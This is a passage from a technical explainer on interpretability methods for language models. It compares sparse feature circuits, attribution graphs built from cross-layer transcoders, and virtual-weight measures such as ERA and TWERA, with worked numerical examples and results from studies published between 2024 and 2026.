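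An edge score measures u's effect on m through d, rather than u's effect on d. In the example, u directly lowers d by 2. If one unit of d added only 0.001 to m, the edge would score −0.002, and a threshold of 0.01 would remove it. An edge can therefore be missing because d hardly affects this output, even though u strongly affects d.

The edge formula also uses one-step gradients from the clean text. If d is well below its firing threshold on that text, its gradient is zero and every edge into it scores zero, even if changing u would make d fire. d can still have a large indirect effect, because that calculation uses its activation on the patch text. Swapping the clean and patch texts can therefore change the edges.

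### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and measure how much of the model's performance remains. They define faithfulness as

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m(C) is the average of m with only the circuit intact, m(M) is the average for the full model, and m(∅) is the average with every node ablated. If these are 3, 5 and 1, faithfulness is 0.5. Completeness is the same fraction computed for everything outside the circuit. Its ideal value is 0, since a high value means that the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit.

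"Sparse Feature Circuits" tests circuits for four kinds of sentence, including some in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". In the 2024 results for Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. For Gemma-2-2b, the 2025 version reports about 500 nodes compared with 50,000 neurons.

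This comparison favors the latents in two ways. First, the nodes include error terms, each of which is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and test circuits without error terms. Removing the residual stream error terms severely disrupts the model, while removing those for the attention and MLP outputs does less damage. Second, their "neurons" include single entries of the residual stream and of attention outputs. These entries do not pass through a nonlinearity of their own, so there is less reason to expect them to match a concept.

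Marks and colleagues (2024) also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, which leaves out the early part of each circuit. Early nodes tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences use different words from those used to find the circuit.

The circuit they annotated by hand, for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, has 86 nodes. Its faithfulness is 0.21, meaning it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance, because they chose a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable. In their interpretation, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the relative clause, and attention moves the number information to the end of the clause, where further latents promote the matching verb form. Over 85% of the circuit's latents also appear in the circuit for agreement across a prepositional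 phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

Faithfulness and completeness do not test the edges, because both are measured by ablating whole nodes. Two graphs with the same nodes and different edges would get the same scores. The comparison with exact effects also covered only nodes. To confirm an edge, a researcher would have to change u, hold the intermediate nodes fixed, and check that d changes as predicted.

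The role of the error terms is also unclear. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a forum post about the relative-clause task in Gemma-2-2b, reports that ablating the residual stream's error terms completely destroys performance. Later latents may depend on information that the dictionaries missed, or a bare reconstruction may be an unusual input that later layers process badly. In the discussion, the post's author calls the second explanation quite plausible.

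### When two signals never come apart

Marks and colleagues also used their circuits in a procedure called SHIFT to edit a classifier that told professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get every example right by using gender alone. Analyzing the labels could not show which signal it had learned, because latents for "she" and latents for nursing would predict them equally well.

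SHIFT starts by finding the circuit behind the classifier's accuracy. For a classifier built on Pythia-70M, it contained 67 latents. Marks and colleagues inspected each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as latents for female names and pronouns. They set those 55 to zero, then optionally retrained the classifier's last layer on the same biased data. For testing, they used equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

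| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random latents ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 chosen latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with the balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

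Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is chance level. After ablation and retraining, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data. In Gemma-2-2b, profession accuracy was 76.0% after ablation alone and 95.0% after retraining.

The ablation leaves the latents for nursing active and those for gender inactive, a combination that a regression on the training data would lack.

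But the intervention did not identify which latents were about gender, because the gender latents and the others both affected the classifier and so belonged in its circuit. Marks and colleagues told them apart by reading other text on which each latent fires, including text in which gender and profession vary separately. SHIFT therefore needs a broader corpus and a person's judgment, but no labeled examples that separate the two signals.

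The random ablations are a weak control, since most latents in a large dictionary are inactive on any given text. Ablating random latents that fire about as often as the chosen ones would be a stronger control. The experiment also doesn't use the circuit's edges, so its success supports only the choice of nodes.

### Backups and averages

When either of two latents is enough to produce the same output, a circuit can omit both. In the earlier OR-gate example, with an output score of 4 − ReLU(4 − 4aᵢ − 4aⱼ) and both activations at 1, the exact indirect effect of each latent and its one-step estimate are both 0.

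The ten-step estimate can find such a pair if both latents are at the same hook point, because it saves computation by moving all the latents there toward their patch values together. With patch values of 0, the two activations sum to less than 1 at five of the ten points, where the gradient is 4. Each latent then scores −2, and the two scores add up to −4, the effect of ablating both. These scores are useful for finding backups, but −2 is a poor estimate of the effect of ablating one latent.

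Backups in later layers are harder to detect if they activate only in response to the ablation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) addresses a version of this problem inside attention by changing the backward pass so that gradients better approximate the effect of ablating several parts together.

Measuring completeness can reveal a backup mechanism outside the circuit, because the rest of the model will still do the task when the circuit is ablated. For subject–verb agreement, ablating a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance even with all the error terms left in place, so strong backups outside that circuit are unlikely.

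A circuit can also miss latents that matter on only some texts. If a latent has an effect of 2 on 4% of the texts and none on the rest, its average effect is 0.08, so a threshold of 0.1 removes it. *How do SAE circuits fail?*, another forum post, looks for such cases in a task where Gemma 2 2B names the first letter of words that start with E. It uses 5,000 prompts and a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for the layer 5 residual stream. Two latents have an average attribution about ten times that of any other, so a very sparse circuit would probably keep only those two. But on about 20% of the prompts, including one with the token "Env", some other latent has the highest attribution.

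These other latents have little overlap with the main two. Only 6% of the failures involve a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either of them, although nearly a quarter of all latents exceed that threshold. The post suggests they may be backups that promote "E" when the main latents don't, but does not test this. Absorption, in which a latent for a specific word fires in place of a general one, is another possible explanation. The post predicts the failures from attribution scores and does not run the reduced circuits, so it doesn't show how often the model would get the answer wrong.

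Averaging can also combine separate mechanisms in one graph. Marks and colleagues grouped contexts automatically, using the model's activations and gradients, and found a circuit for each group. The circuit for one group, in which the model predicts "to" before a verb, contained two mechanisms for what had looked like a single behavior. One handles words that "to" can follow directly, as in "excited to", and the other handles objects that come before "to", as in "asked us to".

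### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Later work has made circuit scores easier to compare, and some of it casts doubt on what the circuits explain. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, supports using attribution to find important parts of a model, but questions whether sparse autoencoder latents are good units for locating known causal variables. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges the 2024 contrast between latent circuits and neuron circuits, arguing that circuits made of neurons can be sparse too.

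MIB avoids choosing one circuit size by combining faithfulness over all sizes. One score adds up faithfulness, and the other adds up its distance from 1. A circuit that leaves out nodes that hurt performance may do better than the full model and have a faithfulness of, say, 1.2, which raises the first score but counts as an error in the second. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extends the benchmark to latents of MLP outputs and adds the four agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. It also gives each error term, the unexplained part of an activation, its own attribution score, which is compared with the latents' scores when selecting the circuit.

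The results also depend on the output measure. A latent that helps choose between "is" and "are" may have no effect on a measure of which noun comes next. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) therefore checks that its measure tracks the intended behavior before using the measure to find circuits.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether circuits stay the same across examples of a task and differ between tasks. They tested six tasks on five models, defining each example's circuit as the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution. When the nodes were attention heads and whole MLPs, a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's shared circuit, the nodes found in at least half of the examples' circuits. But ablating a task's own shared circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's.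 With MLP neurons as nodes, the circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but the median overlap with the shared circuit fell to 3.9%.

The choice of attribution method also had a large effect on the circuits found. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients with a method that uses a different backward signal. For attention heads and MLPs, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

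These figures are for heads, MLPs and neurons. Li and Subramani's evidence about latents is only preliminary, but it suggests that circuits of latents do not achieve both consistency and specificity either. They also treat a circuit as a set of nodes and take its edges from the model's full graph, so their tests do not show whether the individual edges of a sparse feature circuit are correct.

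## Attribution graphs: edges as contributions to another latent

An edge in an attribution graph measures how much one latent contributes to another, regardless of the second latent's effect on the output, whereas an edge in a sparse feature circuit estimates how much one latent affects the output through another. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published the method in March 2025, extending the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues. Each graph describes a single prompt. Its edges are exact for a rewritten version of the model, but this doesn't establish how well they describe the original model.

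### Cross-layer transcoders

Each latent of a cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder direction for every MLP output it contributes to, from its own layer to the last. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer L is

ŷ(L) = Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ(L)

where the sum runs over every latent that reads at layer L or earlier, and dᵢ(L) is the decoder direction of latent i for layer L. (The formula leaves out constants.) Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together, with one loss that adds up the reconstruction errors of every MLP and a sparsity penalty.

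Their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million latents. About 88 of them fire on an average token, and the normalized reconstruction error is about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable Anthropic model, they trained 30 million latents. About 235 of these fire on an average token, and the error is 21.7%.

Cross-layer transcoders remove repetition from the graphs because each latent can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same vector at several layers in a row, and per-layer transcoders use new latents for each step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder needed Copenhagen latents only at layer 1. The average path length was 3.7 in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer one.

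### The local replacement model

The rest of the model is still nonlinear after the MLPs are replaced. Each head's attention pattern (the weights it gives to different positions) depends on the residual stream, and so does the normalization denominator, the number by which the model divides each vector before passing it to a layer. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt, record both, and treat them as constants. With the error terms added, the result is what they call the local replacement model, whose only remaining nonlinearities are the thresholds of its latents.

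The graph's nodes are active latents, token embeddings, error terms and candidate next tokens. A latent that fires on three tokens gives three nodes. The edge from a source latent s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of the source's activation adds to the target's score before the threshold, called its pre-activation. This weight adds up all the routes from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction that pass through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but not through another latent. The route straight up the residual stream contributes the virtual weight, which is the same on every prompt. The routes through attention depend on the pattern. If one unit of the source would add 2.5 to the target under full attention, and the head gives the source's token 0.6 of its attention, that route contributes 1.5 to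 w.

Because everything between the latents is now linear, the target's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges:

hₜ = Σₛ A(s→t)

Suppose a target with a threshold of 3 has three sources, P, Q and R:

| Source | Activation | Weight w | Edge | Target's activation without this source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| R | 2 | −2 | −4 | 9 |

The edges sum to 5, which is above the threshold, so the target has an activation of 5. Without Q, the sum is 2, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 5 to 0 even though Q's edge is only 3. The edges add up exactly to the pre-activation, but each latent's causal effect on the activation also depends on the threshold. R lowers the target's activation, which would be 9 without it. All four latents are active on this prompt, so a co-activation count would not distinguish R's role from P's.

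One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that does this for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The library needs only a prompt, whereas earlier tools for sparse feature circuits needed a set of texts and an output measure. Later work, such as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), uses the library with the same edge formula.

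Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Their default settings typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

### Edges between tokens: an acronym

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The attribution graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". For example, three latents respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. All three have positive edges to the same later latents, which promote a D in the right place in the acronym. These later latents feed a group of latents for "DAG", which promotes the answer.

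The edges from the words to the letters run from earlier tokens to later ones. A latent that fires on "Digital" and one that promotes D at the end of the prompt fire on different tokens here, so a same-token count would exclude the pair. A count over the whole prompt would include it, but would also pair the "Digital" latents with those that promote A, which belong to the path from "Analytics".

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group's activations, a stronger intervention than setting them to zero. Suppressing the latents for a word weakened the latents for its first letter. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group also weakened the group that promotes "DA", as the graph predicts.

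The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention can't show.

### Active together on parallel paths

Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the same model predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence. One path in the graph starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general, including football. Another starts at latents for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and leads to basketball latents, which have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

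Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the model's score for "basketball" but a comparatively small effect on the other group. For latents that fire on the words themselves, suppressing the "sport" latents could not have affected the Jordan latents, because "sport" comes after "Jordan" and a later token cannot affect an earlier one. The informative result is that suppressing the Jordan latents did little to the "sport" latents. The attribution graph shows the two groups contributing separately to the answer, whereas a co-occurrence graph over sentences could easily join them, since both are active in this sentence and probably in many others about athletes.

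An arithmetic prompt gives a similar result for latents that fire on the same token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", one path computes the last digit of the sum and others estimate its size. Latents from these paths are active together on the equals sign. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 disrupted the whole last-digit path, including the latents for 6 + 9 and for sums ending in 5, but left the latents for a sum near 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, with the tens digit still correct.

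### How well the graphs predict interventions

These case studies test the graphs coarsely. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppress whole groups of latents and typically report the range of layers at which the intervention has its largest effect. Some groups also require strong suppression. For example, suppressing the single latent that promotes A in the acronym had only a minor effect on the output until they set it to −5 times its original value.

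For a broader test, they calculated an influence score for each pair of nodes. They took the absolute values of each node's incoming edges and rescaled them to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and the influence of one node on another is the sum of the strengths of all paths from the first to the second. In the example above, the edges 6, 3 and −4 become 0.46, 0.23 and 0.31. If half of P's input comes from an earlier latent with no other path to the target, that latent's influence on the target is 0.5 × 0.46, or 0.23.

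On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graph and recorded the change in each later latent as a fraction of its original activation. The Spearman correlation between influence and the size of this change was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graph was fairly good at predicting which effects would be larger. The test does not show whether the graph predicts the direction of the effects, because both quantities are unsigned. It also does not check single edges, because influence includes paths of every length.

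Ablating an edge's source is a nearly circular test of that edge. With attention frozen, the change in the target's pre-activation follows from the same decoder directions, attention patterns and encoder direction that gave the edge its weight. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct interactions. The useful evidence comes from indirect effects. If latent A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A is almost guaranteed to reduce B, but whether C also drops depends on how the original model responds to the change.

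Ameisen and colleagues also made the same perturbations in the local replacement model and in the original model, and compared how the later activations changed. One layer after the intervention, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. In the appendix, the similarity ranges from 60% to 80%, depending on the layer and the type of perturbation. The errors then compound from layer to layer, and the size of the change becomes much less accurate than its direction. They suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause. They froze attention in both models, so the comparison leaves out any error from freezing it.

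Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) also finds the two types about equally good at replacing the MLPs of an image classifier. Both stay close to the original model when they replace only the MLPs in late layers, but do worse when they replace all the MLPs.

*DifFRACT* (2026) directly compares attribution-graph edges with co-activation as ways to choose which latents to intervene on in an image generator. The interventions were meant to correct the model's default color for an object. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, latents chosen by their edges corrected the color more often and destroyed the object less often than those chosen by co-activation. They still destroyed the object in a third of cases, so the edges were not a reliable guide.

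### Edges that depend on attention

An attribution graph computed with frozen attention can leave out the most important part of a computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but does not show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues say that this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

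Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of the gap by splitting up attention scores. A head scores each earlier position by combining its vector with the vector at the current position through a fixed matrix W. If latents describe both vectors, the score is

Σᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ)

plus terms for the biases and errors, where latent i is active at the current position and latent j at the earlier one. Each term belongs to a pair of latents and is zero if either is inactive. Neither latent has to change the other's activation, because the two interact inside the head.

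In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carry "Sally" forward seem to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle latents at "Sally" from the score calculation in a chosen subset of roughly 3–10% of the heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

A question about a banana's color shows what the frozen graph leaves out. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graphs for both questions have strong edges from latents on "banana", and the differences between those latents don't explain the answers. The graphs differ more clearly in which heads carry the edges. Pairs of "yellow" and "banana" latents raise the attention scores of one set of heads and lower those of another, while pairs of "red" and "banana" latents do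 the opposite. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" latent and added a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

The method is less simple than transcoder graphs. Two latents many layers apart can be connected through a huge number of sequences of heads, so Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighboring layers. But this puts the nonlinear MLPs back in the graph, and an edge through an MLP may be accurate only for inputs very close to the prompt. The method also explains each position's attention score separately, although a head's attention depends on how the scores of all positions compare.

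Other work approaches this problem differently. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models further so that they use sparse attention patterns. Most attention components then have no effect on the computation, which makes it easier to find the ones that carry an edge. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from interpretable components and measures how much of the score those components leave unexplained. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks up the model's weights instead of its activations. Its graphs include edges from the parts that compute attention keys, which help determine where a head attends.

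### Error nodes and shortcuts

Error nodes limit how far back a researcher can trace a path, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show what led to the refusal.

Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids this problem because there is nothing to reconstruct. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does this in Llama 3.1 8B, with attention and normalization frozen. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the subject–verb agreement tasks of Marks and colleagues. However, the method also has to replace the neurons' own nonlinearity with a linear approximation.

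A graph with small error terms can still describe the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a hand-built model of two MLP layers. The model takes inputs a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer fires if both pairs differ.

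With enough sparsity pressure, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents formed a lookup table, with one latent for each of the four inputs where both comparisons are true. These latents wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The cross-layer graph would therefore have edges straight from the input latents to the answer, although the model cannot produce the answer without the intermediate comparisons. A per-layer transcoder found the real second step.

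The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of all of a latent's decoder directions joined into one vector. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of 2, while four latents that each write a vector of length 1 to a single layer have a total length of 4. Once an early latent is active, using it to write to later layers adds less to the penalty than activating new latents there.

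The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active latents at layer 0 as at later layers, while comparable per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. The two types also produced different attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2b completing a phrase in the MIT software license with "sell". The per-layer graph included latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent latents and suggested pure memorization. The researchers call this evidence "suggestive but not definitive", since the true circuit is unknown and the per-layer transcoders could be wrong instead.

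Per-layer transcoders can also learn a different mechanism from the one they replace. An Anthropic note in the Transformer Circuits Thread shows this with a toy network that computes absolute values.

To detect a shortcut, a researcher has to intervene on the original model's steps as well as on the latents. In the toy model, this means changing the inputs while preventing the second layer from seeing the first layer's new output. If the shortcut edges were right, the second layer's output would still change, but in the real model it stays the same. Confirming an attribution edge therefore takes a different experiment from confirming an edge in either of the other graphs:

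| | Co-occurrence graph | Sparse feature circuit | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | A latent, usually from one dictionary | A latent or error term at one of several hook points | An active transcoder latent on one token, an embedding, an error term or an output |
| Meaning of an edge | How strongly two latents co-activate | Estimated effect of the source on the output measure through the target | Direct contribution of the source to the target's pre-activation |
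| Direction | None, unless the researcher adds a rule | From an earlier hook point to a later one | From an earlier layer to a later one, on the same or a later token |
| Sign | None for counts and Jaccard scores; correlations can be negative | Whether the change in the source raises or lowers the output measure | Whether the source raises or lowers the target's pre-activation |
| Scope | A corpus | A task, averaged over a set of texts | One prompt |
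| Test that would refute an edge | On new text of the same kind, the pair's score falls below the cutoff | When the source changes and can act only through the target, the output measure does not change as predicted | When the source's input changes and the steps that the edge skips are blocked in the original model, the target's pre-activation does not change as predicted |

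## Latents that never fire together: unused connections and suppression

Two latents in different layers can have a strong connection in the dictionary's weights and still never fire on the same token. A co-activation count of zero can mean either that the connection has no effect on real text or that the earlier latent suppresses the later one through it.

### Virtual weights

Dunefsky and colleagues showed that when per-layer transcoders replace the MLPs, one latent's direct contribution to a later latent on the same token splits into two factors:

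aₛ · (dₛ · eₜ)

The source's activation aₛ depends on the text. The inner product of the source's decoder direction with the target's encoder direction doesn't, and this is the virtual weight V. For cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues add up all the source's decoder directions that the target can read:

V = (Σ dₛ(L)) · eₜ

where L runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. Suppose the source reads at layer 3 and the target at layer 6, and the source's decoder directions for layers 3, 4 and 5 have inner products of 0.4, 0.5 and −0.1 with the target's encoder direction. Then V is 0.8, and whenever the source has an activation of 5, it adds 4 to the target's pre-activation (ignoring the model's rescaling step and any routes through attention).

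An ablation on a single prompt gives less general information. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that it might show a latent for Polish surnames activating a later latent, but not whether a latent for English surnames would do the same on another prompt. They tested their method by trying, without reading any of the text, to work out what randomly chosen latents in GPT-2 small respond to.

One of these was a layer-8 latent that received input from a layer-6 latent. The two layer-0 latents with the strongest virtual weights to the layer-6 latent responded to Eastern European surnames and English surnames, respectively, so the layer-6 latent probably responded to surnames in general. Other inputs responded to semicolons, opening parentheses and years. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the layer-8 latent fires on semicolons in citations with several references, and the texts that activated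 it most did include such semicolons. Their guess was not based on virtual weights alone, because they also used activations from prompts whose words they couldn't see.

### Why superposition produces unused connections

A dictionary has many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and almost every earlier latent has a non-zero virtual weight to almost every later one. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition.

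Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study the consequences in a small network that compresses a list of concept strengths x into fewer numbers and then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The entries of WᵀW are the weights between concepts. For perfect copying, each concept would need a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to all others. But if the network has only two dimensions for five concepts, it can arrange their directions in a regular pentagon. If each direction has length 1, each concept has a weight of 0.31 to its two neighbors and −0.81 to the other two. These weights don't help with copying, but they do little harm if concepts rarely appear together, because a bias of −0.31 cancels the weights of 0.31 and the ReLU removes anything negative.

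Such weights are called interference weights. In another version of the toy model, the concepts form two sets of 100, and concepts from different sets never appear together. The weights between the sets vary more than those within a set, and some are strongly negative. A likely reason is that these weights do little harm, since a negative input to a unit that would be inactive anyway changes nothing.

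Ignoring small weights would not solve the problem. Olah and colleagues also trained a network with 128 concepts in 16 dimensions to compute something more complex than a copy, and its useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size. They describe all these results as very preliminary.

Ameisen and colleagues found signs of interference in their 18-layer model. They listed the largest virtual weights of a latent that promotes the names of games. Many of the latents these weights connected it to were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

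Ameisen and colleagues then sampled 1,000 latents that are active on addition prompts and checked all their connections against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected latents that never fired together. They say this suggests interference but isn't conclusive, because the text may not have included the few tokens on which a connection matters.

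### Weighting connections by co-activation

One way to filter out unused connections is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target fires. Ameisen and colleagues describe two versions. The first is expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA = E[1(aₜ > 0) aₛ] · V

Here E is the average over all tokens, and 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 when the target fires and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the source's average direct contribution over all tokens, with the contribution counted as zero wherever the target is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues credit Dunefsky and colleagues with computing ERA earlier.

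The second version is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = (E[aₜ aₛ] / E[aₜ]) · V

The fraction is the mean of the source's activation, weighted by how strongly the target fires on each token. Ameisen and colleagues prefer this weighting because latents often activate weakly on a mixture of unrelated things. Dividing by E[aₜ] also keeps targets from scoring low just because they rarely fire.

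Suppose three latents have connections to the same target:

| Source | Virtual weight | Weighted mean activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

P has by far the largest virtual weight, but it never fires with the target, so its score is zero, as intended. But Q now ranks first, although its weight is only a sixth of R's. Ranking by weighted mean activation alone would give the same order, Q, R, P, so the virtual weights don't affect the order here. Ameisen and colleagues warn that, in practice, many connections with extremely small virtual weights have high TWERA scores.

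Q's score is correct, since Q does add about 0.2 to the target's pre-activation when the target fires. But the score is high because Q is very active, not because the two latents are strongly connected. A source with an activation of 4 on every token would have a weighted mean of 4 for every target, even unrelated ones. The Jaccard score between such a source and a rare target would at least be low. Shared causes can also raise TWERA. If both latents respond to contracts, they will often fire together, and even a small accidental overlap between their directions can produce a fairly high TWERA.

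Still, the correction made the game-name connections much easier to interpret. Another latent for game names and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top of the list, while many unrelated latents dropped out. TWERA has also been useful for latents that respond to harmful requests, where the strongest inputs included latents for specific kinds of harm.

Another approach is to choose a narrow domain and use the virtual weights unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only latents active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, latents that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from latents for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This method uses activity to select the latents but not to weight their connections.

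### Measuring what a connection does to the output

Whether two latents fire together does not show whether their connection is useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measure usefulness more directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder, then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

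The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight raises the score of "utions" every time "IN" appears, which can only make the model's predictions worse. The harm is small because other contributions keep the probability of "utions" low.

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Its helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight V from a latent to an output token with probability p, this is

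½ V² E[aₛ² p(1 − p)]

Suppose the latent has an activation of 1. A weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.125, which is almost 280 times as large.

The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", which lead to plausible continuations in capital letters. But large virtual weights are not always misleading. The largest weights from one latent for Chinese text were helpful and easy to interpret, while those from a latent for French word endings led to Arabic script.

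Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference would not be enough to make the model sparse, and that a better set of units than tokens and latents may be needed.

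They regard ERA and TWERA as proxies for effectiveness, and found that a modified version of expected attribution gave results similar to those of their own measure. Large models need proxies because measuring the helpfulness of every virtual weight takes too much compute.

Other researchers try to prevent unwanted connections during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models on Python code with most of their weights set to zero, then isolates the small circuits behind simple tasks. Turner and colleagues note that this sparsity makes models less capable, and cite a replication in which the small circuits could be unfaithful to the model's computation.

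### Suppression

If one latent completely suppresses another, the two never fire together, so their ERA and TWERA are both zero. Suppose a target has a threshold of 3 and receives an input of 5 from other latents on each of two tokens. A suppressor with a virtual weight of −1.5 to the target is inactive on the first token and has an activation of 4 on the second. On the second token, the target's pre-activation is 5 − 6 = −1, which is below the threshold, so the target doesn't fire. Both scores are zero even though ablating the suppressor on that token would raise the target's activation from 0 to 5.

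If the virtual weight were only −0.25, the target's activation would be 5 on the first token and 4 on the second. The weighted mean of the suppressor's activation would be 16/9, or about 1.8, giving a TWERA of −0.44. A weak suppressor can therefore have a score further from zero than one that suppresses the target completely.

Looking for negative correlations doesn't help much. If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens and never together, their correlation is only about −0.01. Many pairs also never fire together simply because they respond to different subjects.

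Ameisen and colleagues describe a case of suppression in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologizes and says that it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" latents promotes the apology. These latents receive input from other latents that are active in almost any conversation with a user, so they tend to be active by default. Latents for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" latents.

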